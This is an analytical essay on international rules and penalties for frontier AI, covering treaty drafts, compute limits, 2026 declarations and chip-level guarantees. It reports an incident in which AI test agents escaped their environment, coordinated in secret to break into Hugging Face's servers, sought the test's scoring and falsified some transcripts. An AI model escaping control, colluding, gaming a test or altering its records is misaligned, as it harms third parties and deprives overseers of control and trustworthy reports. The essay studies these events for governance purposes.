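# Binding AI Systems to Agreed Protocols, with Penalties Enforced Across Borders

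## What the rules would bind, and what a penalty would be

Proposals to bind AI systems to agreed protocols set rules that AI systems, the companies that develop them or the states that host them must follow. They also set a penalty for breaking those rules, which several countries enforce together. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The rules range from a duty to test a model before release to a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use, and the penalties range from fines to trade sanctions. As of December 2026, no agreement that includes both the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, contains such a penalty.

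### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed test environment, but they escaped, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

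The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. However, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's view that the intruders were after the answers and that they reached five customer datasets.

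OpenAI invited METR to investigate, chose which dates it could examine, and could strike out any non-public information. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, and it reports that OpenAI made no unmarked cuts that mattered to the conclusions. It also admits in a footnote that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future affected some judgment calls in the drafting. There is no good reason to doubt the main findings, but a company that can refuse the next investigation has leverage over its investigators, and few courts would want to base a fine on evidence gathered that way.

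On 16 November, without waiting for an international process, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

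Bonta is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. It had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua. If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would come to about $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. If the court instead counted, for example, each person a misleading statement reached, the total could be very large. Either way, the order to change practices probably matters more than the money.

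All of this is one state's law applied to a company on its own territory. Yet the Attorney General of California alleges that in similar incidents OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If one of those governments wanted its own penalty, it could complain to Washington or open a criminal case at home. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, might help it get evidence for that case. But the convention leaves punishment to national courts and concerns intentional break-ins, whereas the Attorney General argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, which is different from intending it. A member of the European Union could turn to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Commission gained the power to levy those fines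 only in August 2026, after the break-in, and the Act covers models on the European market, so it is doubtful that it applies to experimental models inside a laboratory. No worldwide body could fine OpenAI, withdraw a licence or cut off its supply of chips, because states have never given one that power.

### What "protocol" means

People in this debate use the word "protocol" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

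"Protocol" can mean a treaty text. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI has no close equivalent, although the Council of Europe has a framework convention on AI and human rights.

"Protocol" can also mean a safety procedure that a company follows. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September 2026, uses "safety protocols" in this sense, for testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.

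Engineers tend to mean a technical mechanism built into a chip or an agent. One example is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about what it is or what it has run, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the owner's account.

The difference determines who can be in breach. A state can breach a treaty, and a company can breach a safety procedure. When a built-in limit fails, someone has either bypassed it or built it badly, and the rules have to specify who is responsible. No treaty covered the July break-in. The technical limit, OpenAI's closed test environment, failed, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI also breached procedure by not following its own internal policies.

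### From a rule to a penalty

Whichever kind of protocol a proposal starts from, it needs the same chain of steps before anyone pays for a breach.

1. A rule, precise enough that two inspectors with the same evidence would agree on whether someone has broken it.
2. Monitoring, so that evidence of a breach reaches somebody other than the violator.
3. A finding of breach, by a court, an agency or a council of states with the authority to decide.
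4. A penalty, which may be a fine, a lost licence, exclusion from a market or a sanction (a penalty that states impose on another state or on its companies or citizens).
5. Appeal and restoration. The accused needs a way to contest the finding, and a violator that has put things right needs a way back in.

The behaviour a rule would ban can be hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses two examples. Self-replication, where an AI system copies itself without human approval, is fairly easy to define because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is harder to define because a system might seek more computing power either to finish a harmless task or to escape control. The essay suggests defining it as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future.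 That is better than having no definition, but it would still cover plenty of ordinary work.

Monitoring for breaches and ruling on them are separate jobs, as the July case shows. METR gathered evidence but had no authority to declare a breach. A San Francisco court has that authority but depends on evidence from OpenAI. California Attorney General Bonta says the company has been slow to hand it over and has answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Pusateri maintains that OpenAI has engaged constructively. The evidence may also need checking, because METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even a fully cooperative company might therefore hand over records that its own systems had altered.

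Appeal and restoration get the least attention, but they affect both compliance and membership. If a penalty cannot be lifted, a violator has little reason to return to the rules once it has absorbed the penalty. A state that fears a false accusation it could not appeal has a reason not to join at all.

### Who can bear a penalty

Four kinds of party can be penalised. The developer, which trains the model, can lose money, a licence or the right to sell in a country. The operator, which puts the model to use, can lose permission to use it. The owner of the chips can lose its supply of new ones, and it can also cut off a customer's access. A state can face sanctions, either for its own projects or for failing to police the companies in its territory.

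In July OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it was easy to know whom to sue. With open-weight models, anyone can download the internal parameters and run the model, so the operator may not be the developer. The developer may then be unable to stop misuse in another country, and may never hear of it. The chip owner is often better placed to stop it, though a data-centre company can plausibly claim that it did not know what its customer was running. Penalising states avoids having to identify the right company, but it hurts many people who had nothing to do with the breach.

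People can restrict, retrain or shut down an AI system, and any sensible protocol would provide for that. But a fine on the system would fall on whoever runs it, because the system owns no money. Shutting it down isn't a punishment in the usual sense either. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were separate runs of a much smaller number of models, and a developer loses almost nothing by ending those runs if it can start 700 more from the same models the next morning. Whether the threat of a shutdown would change a system's behaviour depends on how the developer trained it, which is a reason to aim the threat at the developer. Some legal scholars have proposed letting AI systems own property, partly so that they would have something to lose, but that would require changing the law. Bonta sued two OpenAI entities and left room for a hundred defendants whose names the state does not yet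 know, but did not name any of the agents as a defendant.

The red-lines essay separates rules for how people use AI from rules for how it is designed, which helps in deciding whom to penalize. A ban on using AI to impersonate someone binds the users and the companies that deploy the system. A requirement that a system never claim to be human, whatever a user tells it to do, binds the developer, because only the developer can build the system that way.

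*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* also argues that fines and even criminal punishment "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". After a catastrophe of that kind there may be nobody left to enforce a penalty, but this objection applies only to penalties imposed after the harm. The essay wants developers to prove before release that their systems will stay within the red lines, as the operators of nuclear plants must, and a regulator that refuses permission to a developer without such proof is still penalising it for not meeting a rule. However, the essay says that developers of today's large language models probably could not supply the proof. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore keep current frontier models off the market, and governments that are counting on those models will be reluctant to sign it.

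### Compute, and why so many rules refer to it

Many proposals set their rules by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

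Compute is an attractive basis for rules because regulators can estimate it before a model exists, and because large amounts of it are hard to hide. A leading AI chip of the 2023 generation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months, and that many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity.

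Training compute, though, is only a rough indicator of how capable a model might be, and it doesn't show how carefully the developer will test it. A compute threshold could have put OpenAI under a rule in July 2026, but it could not have detected that agents were leaving the test environment. Some governments have started to refer instead to "capability thresholds", meaning levels of skill at dangerous tasks. These are closer to what people are worried about, but a regulator can tell whether a model has reached one only by testing the finished or half-finished model with the developer's cooperation.

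### Where governments stood in December 2026

Four international appeals dominated the discussion at the end of 2026. None included a penalty, but some went further toward one than others.

The oldest is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organisations urged governments to reach a political agreement on prohibited AI uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. They asked for robust enforcement mechanisms but did not specify them. By early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

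The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models followed a year later, on 21 September 2026, led by Norway and Finland. It calls for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also calls for governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise. Finally, it calls for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published that day has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States,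 China, the United Kingdom or France, although the call remained open for others to join.

Of the four, this one comes closest to a working system, because an institution with those powers would cover the rule and the monitoring. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the call does not specify whether they could find anyone in breach or do anything about it.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. This one was signed by states and by companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, with a note that the list was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, lists nine states, now including the United Kingdom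 and Japan, and nine companies. Unlike the Canadian version, it also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities.

The developers who signed promised to build in ways of shutting down the models they control, including models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. That would cover a test like the one in July. They also promised strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which would require little where those standards are weak. The closest the declaration comes to a penalty is a line in which policy makers recognise the need for legal frameworks to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated purpose of these frameworks is partly to give AI companies legal certainty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA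 thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. That is hard to dispute, because the text contains no shared limit on risk, so even identifying a breach would be difficult. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

Three days after Paris, Norway and the United Kingdom signed a statement on AI cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the usual disclaimer that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The two governments chose not to be bound, although they trust each other and largely agree about AI safety.

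UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most recent appeal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the suggested starting point as agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him speaking about AI companies at the Security Council the next day: "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable." He pointed to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

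In his reported remarks, Guterres proposed no AI counterpart to the regulators that can ground an airline's fleet or withdraw a medicine. The existing UN bodies have other purposes: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. The White House reached an agreement in September 2026 under which AI executives would mainly regulate themselves. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General after a decade in office, which leaves the one-year deadline to a successor.

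## The case for a treaty with inspections and escalating sanctions

People who want a binding treaty think voluntary declarations and national laws are inadequate because a country that holds back on AI gives up money and military power but still faces nearly the same risk if its rivals carry on. They worry mostly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If nobody could control such a system, it would endanger every country, including those that had refused to build it.

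*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit known for its view that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their case for a treaty doesn't depend on that view, though. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they say is many experts' estimate, would be unacceptable in any other industry.

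The same logic applies to companies. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would continue without him. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats AI executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. An executive who fears the technology but expects a rival to build it anyway can't solve the problem alone, and neither can a government in the same position.

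### Where the penalty comes in

Suppose a government values being first to ASI at *g*, and thinks that building it carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cost *L*. If its rival has stopped, the government does better by stopping too whenever *pL* is greater than *g*. All it needs is assurance that the rival really has stopped, and inspectors can provide that. If *g* is greater than *pL*, the government has a reason to build in secret even after its rival stops. A treaty can still hold it back if inspectors would catch it with probability *d* and the penalty would cost it *c*, provided that

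*g* < *pL* + *dc*

For example, let *g* be 10, *L* be 100 and *p* be 5%. The expected loss from catastrophe is 5, so the expected penalty has to exceed 5. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty itself has to exceed 10, which is more than the prize is worth. The weaker the inspections, the harsher the penalty has to be, so a mild penalty works only if inspectors catch almost every cheat.

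Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. If both claims are right, the two countries could rely mainly on inspections to uphold a treaty. Penalties would matter mainly for governments that think *p* is tiny, which are also the least likely to sign.

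### What the MIRI agreement would ban

Proposals for a treaty limit on compute predate the MIRI text. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a short draft treaty that would cap training compute globally but left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues published a much fuller agreement in November 2025, with draft articles, commentary and precedents from arms control.

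The agreement would sort training runs by size. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP so that developers couldn't keep improving old systems.

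These limits are low. The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that has been free to download since January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable as methods improve.

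To keep secret training runs small, the agreement would also forbid large groups of AI chips outside monitored facilities. The limit is 16 "H100-equivalents", the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic training speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴. Linking many small clusters would make training faster, so the limit also applies to chips in different places that work together.

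Limits on chips alone wouldn't stop progress, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, and that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut it about sevenfold. So they want to restrict research into better training methods and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so inspectors could interview many of them and rely on whistleblowers for the rest.

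The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which makes it easier to accept but leaves a gap that has grown since November 2025. If the agreement had come into force in June 2026, the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face would already have existed, and a ban on new training would not have stopped OpenAI from testing them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures.

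The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council that runs the agreement. The council would need both votes to approve anything, and either country could veto a decision by the technical body that does the daily work. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power lies and makes the agreement quick to change. They expect most other countries to join because the United States and China want them to, in return for security and access to permitted AI infrastructure. Countries that held out could face economic sanctions.

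### One undeclared training run

The most explicit account of enforcement is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Much of its wording matches the agreement by Scher and colleagues, including the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They differ mainly in who decides. The annotated draft would create an international agency modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its 15-member executive council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and would decide by majority, with no vetoes.

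Suppose that a company in a member state secretly starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit set by Scher and colleagues. It uses 2,000 H100s, which would have cost about $60 million at 2025 prices, and the run will take a little over six weeks. On day 10 an engineer at the site tells a neighbouring government. (The draft would oblige members to protect such people from retaliation and offer them asylum.)

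**Clarification.** The neighbour notifies the suspected state and sends a copy to the council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the chemical weapons treaty allows. If it replied on day 15 that the building is a weather-forecasting centre, that wouldn't help it much, because members must register every chip cluster above the limit, whatever its purpose, and the drafters count every supercomputer as such a cluster.

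The neighbour requests a "challenge inspection", a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then votes. If a majority agrees, the suspected state has another 24 hours to let inspectors in, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both states have to approve the inspectors, so the agency would keep lists of acceptable names ready. If nobody stalls, the team gets inside on about day 17, when the run is roughly two-fifths complete.

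The procedure takes about a week, so there would be time to stop this run only if a tip came in the first five weeks. A cheat could halve the time by doubling the number of chips, but the building would then be harder to hide. All this assumes that somebody notices the run and that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, and both are large assumptions.

If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. A state that had only failed to police one of its companies would probably hand over the chips, and the matter could end there. The list doesn't include deleting a trained model. The council could presumably order that too, since the list isn't exhaustive, but a trained model fits on a few disks and is much easier to hide than 2,000 chips.

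**Sanctions.** If the state refuses, other members can restrict trade with it and its assets, ban its officials from travelling, and appeal to the UN Security Council. The agency's council can only call for sanctions, so each government would have to decide whether to bear the cost of imposing them. The draft carefully specifies when military action must stop but, strangely, sets no condition for lifting sanctions.

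As a last resort, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. Article XII of the draft requires these "protective actions" to be necessary and proportionate and to limit harm to civilians where practical. It rules out annexation and regime change. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can apply the same remedies to the attacker if it finds that the attack was unnecessary or badly targeted.

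These safeguards are weaker than they look. Any single member can launch a Protective Action on "credible evidence", without a vote of the council. It must try milder measures first except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would clearly include a training run due to finish in under a month. The evidence must also concern an attempt to build ASI, but under both MIRI texts, unauthorised development above the training limits is presumed to be aimed at ASI. A company that exceeded those limits without authorisation would therefore meet that part of the test even if it were training a model smaller than DeepSeek-R1 to answer customers' emails. The requirement of proportionality would then be the only remaining safeguard against an airstrike on its data centre.

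To reduce the risk of a hasty attack, the drafters chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states would wait for a ruling. They point out that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Most arms-control treaties leave the threat of attack implicit, but the drafters argue for writing it down because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can include limits on its use. This is a reasonable argument for having an Article XII, but it would support a stricter version at least as well, such as one that required a council vote unless the run was days from completion.

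Under the council that Scher and colleagues propose, the response to the same run would depend on where it took place. If the company were in Brazil, Washington and Beijing could approve an inspection within hours. But Article III, as written, would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each power to watch the other with its own satellites and spies, and to enforce compliance in parallel. The real restraint on each would be knowing that the other could resume training. The 15-member council avoids this veto in theory, but it would require the two strongest military powers to accept inspections that a majority of other states can impose on them, and neither is likely to agree to that soon.

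The annotated draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to export or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, the state would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build ASI. So would states that never joined, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

### Whether pre-emptive force would be lawful

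The drafters base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. They write that they are "not well-versed in international law", and this is the part of the draft that most needs a lawyer's review.

Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers read it to allow a first strike against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no choice of means. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

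A strike to stop the training of an AI model would be harder to justify in law than a strike on a reactor under construction. Nobody has attacked anyone, and the developer may not intend to. The fear is that it will lose control of what it builds and cause harm by accident. Arguably, the law should treat a threat to all human life differently, and governments might well change it if they came to believe in that threat. Under current law, an airstrike on the imagined data centre would almost certainly be illegal without the consent of the state concerned or a decision of the Security Council.

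The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases are evidence that powerful states will use force against weapons programmes, but lawyers dispute the legality of all three, so the cases do little to show that the law permits such force.

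Consent might make the clause lawful between members. Each would agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, and international law allows a state to consent to force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. But an assembly of the members makes that decision, whereas Article XII leaves it to whichever state feels threatened. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years ahead still binds a government that opposes the attack when it happens. And the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

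None of this helps against a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, including a duty to tolerate enforcement. If members bombed a non-party's data centre, that state could itself claim self-defence and lawfully shoot back.

The Security Council offers a better legal route. It can declare a threat to international peace and then authorise sanctions or force against any country, whether or not it has signed an AI treaty. Doing so requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If Washington and Beijing were already leading the coalition, approval would be plausible for action against a smaller country, but not against any of those five. The annotated draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try before force, but a state can skip it in an emergency.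 Making authorisation compulsory for force against non-parties would delay action, but it would remove the most serious legal objection to the draft.

### Abuse by authoritarian governments

A government that wants to control its population could find these texts useful. They would concentrate chips in known places and require the state to monitor what people run on them. The annotated draft suggests tracking the jobs and whereabouts of researchers who used to work on restricted topics. It would also forbid members to fund, teach or publish banned research. The draft notes that the US government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the design of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban violates free speech.

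Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would reduce the risk of abuse.

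This reply is more convincing the sooner one expects superintelligence. Some extra surveillance is a minor drawback to someone who expects it within a few years, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now for protection from a distant problem. The reply also works better for democracies, where courts and newspapers can enforce a narrow reading of the state's powers, than for China, whose government would help run the agreement. The promise of asylum would help Chinese whistleblowers only if they managed to leave the country.

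Some Americans will object on other grounds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. The leader always loses the most in a freeze, so the United States would have to be more worried than China, or get something else in return.

### Political will, and treaties that ask for less

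The most obvious objection is that no major government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, but they want a text ready for when leaders change their minds. The July 2026 break-in might have changed leaders' minds, but by December it had led only to declarations without penalties. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged Washington and Beijing to discuss the loss of control over AI models at talks planned for September 2026, but warned against expecting a treaty from them.

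Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a staged version, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full agreement. This is how arms control has usually developed. The annotated draft acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps but advises against them, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Each year of delay puts more chips in more places and, if the estimate of threefold progress holds, makes a given limit three times less strict in practice. But governments that won't yet accept a request for information will not agree to airstrikes, so a staged approach may be the only one available.

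A framework convention formalises the gradual approach. States first sign a general treaty with shared aims, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, meaning further treaties with specific duties. Each state then decides whether to join each protocol. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came about this way, two years after a framework convention that set no limits on chemicals. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a similar convention on AI. AI's possible harms range from human rights abuses to threats to international peace, which is too wide a range for a single set of detailed rules to cover sensibly.

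The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, is more specific about what the general treaty should contain. The treaty would commit states to sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about humanity's future. A protocol on public safety and security would deal with the most dangerous systems. CIGI wants states to adopt the convention and its protocols quickly.

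Under a framework convention alone, the imagined run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break no rule. It would become a breach only after states had agreed on a protocol with a limit, and only in countries that had joined that protocol. Governments that object to inspections could sign the convention and take part in its meetings without joining the protocol. This makes the design much easier to negotiate, but it is a serious weakness if restraint is wasted unless every country exercises it.

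*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would be binding but not ban large training runs outright. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

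The conditional treaty is easier to defend to a government that doubts the danger, because it would place little burden on that government unless auditors found something alarming. But it would depend heavily on the auditors, who would have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to continue, whereas auditors under the MIRI agreement would measure how much compute a developer used. The developer's own government would have every reason to dispute a judgment about danger. If the company behind the imagined run ignored an order to pause, other countries would have to choose, as under the MIRI drafts, between imposing sanctions that also hurt themselves and letting the run finish.

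## The case for building the rules into chips and AI agents

A treaty with inspectors works only if somebody notices a breach, a council rules on it and governments are willing to punish it. Another group of proposals tries to make breaches difficult in the first place. In the same way, European law requires heavy lorries to carry a limiter that holds them to about 90 km/h, so the police only have to catch drivers who tamper with it. If an AI chip can't run a forbidden computation, or an AI agent won't carry out a forbidden order, there should be far fewer breaches to punish.

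Built-in limits also allow milder penalties, which governments are much more likely to impose than ruinous ones. The government in the earlier example valued being first to superintelligence at 10 and expected a loss of 5 from catastrophe. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty had to exceed 10 to deter it. If built-in limits block nine out of ten attempts, and inspectors catch failed attempts as often as successful ones, the net gain from trying falls from 5 to 0.5, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

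Built-in rules also require less trust. A government that keeps its promises may be unable to prove it without letting rivals inspect its data centres, and a signed statement from a chip reveals much less than an inspection. A government also cannot promise that its successor will behave the same way, but the successor can't change a rule in the hardware just by changing policy.

### How the chip mechanism works

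The most detailed proposal for hardware-enabled mechanisms (features built into AI chips that report or limit how people use them) is a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes a design called flexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also read some of the AI chip's internal state.

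The guarantee processor would use a private key, stored inside the enclosure, to sign claims about what the AI chip had run, which is the attestation described earlier. It could also enforce a set of rules by stopping any computation that broke them. The states in the agreement would sign the rules cryptographically, and the processor would reject any version without the right signatures.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a wipe of all secrets, including the private key, and the chip could no longer prove anything. The manufacturer could also design the chip to disable itself permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the study, adds that the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock for any rule that depends on time. It suggests a certification for the processor similar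 to FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic devices.

### Proving compliance or enforcing it

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only supply proof of compliance. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing proof, the other states retaliate, most likely by dropping their own restraint. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and no state can rewrite the rules alone.

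On 2,000 H100-class chips, the secret training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP imagined earlier would pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about two weeks. Under a verification-based agreement, the run would continue, but the company would have no signed records to show that it had stayed below the limit, whereas under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would stop. For that to work, the chips would need a record of how much training the model had already received. Otherwise the company could stop just short of the limit, save the partly trained model and resume as if it were starting a new run.

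Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based agreements are probably more stable than ruleset-based ones. This is despite the fact that a state that wanted to leave a ruleset-based agreement would have to build up a new supply of unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

Their argument uses a simple model of two rival powers. Each values the status quo at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first to defect wins the race with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

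*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

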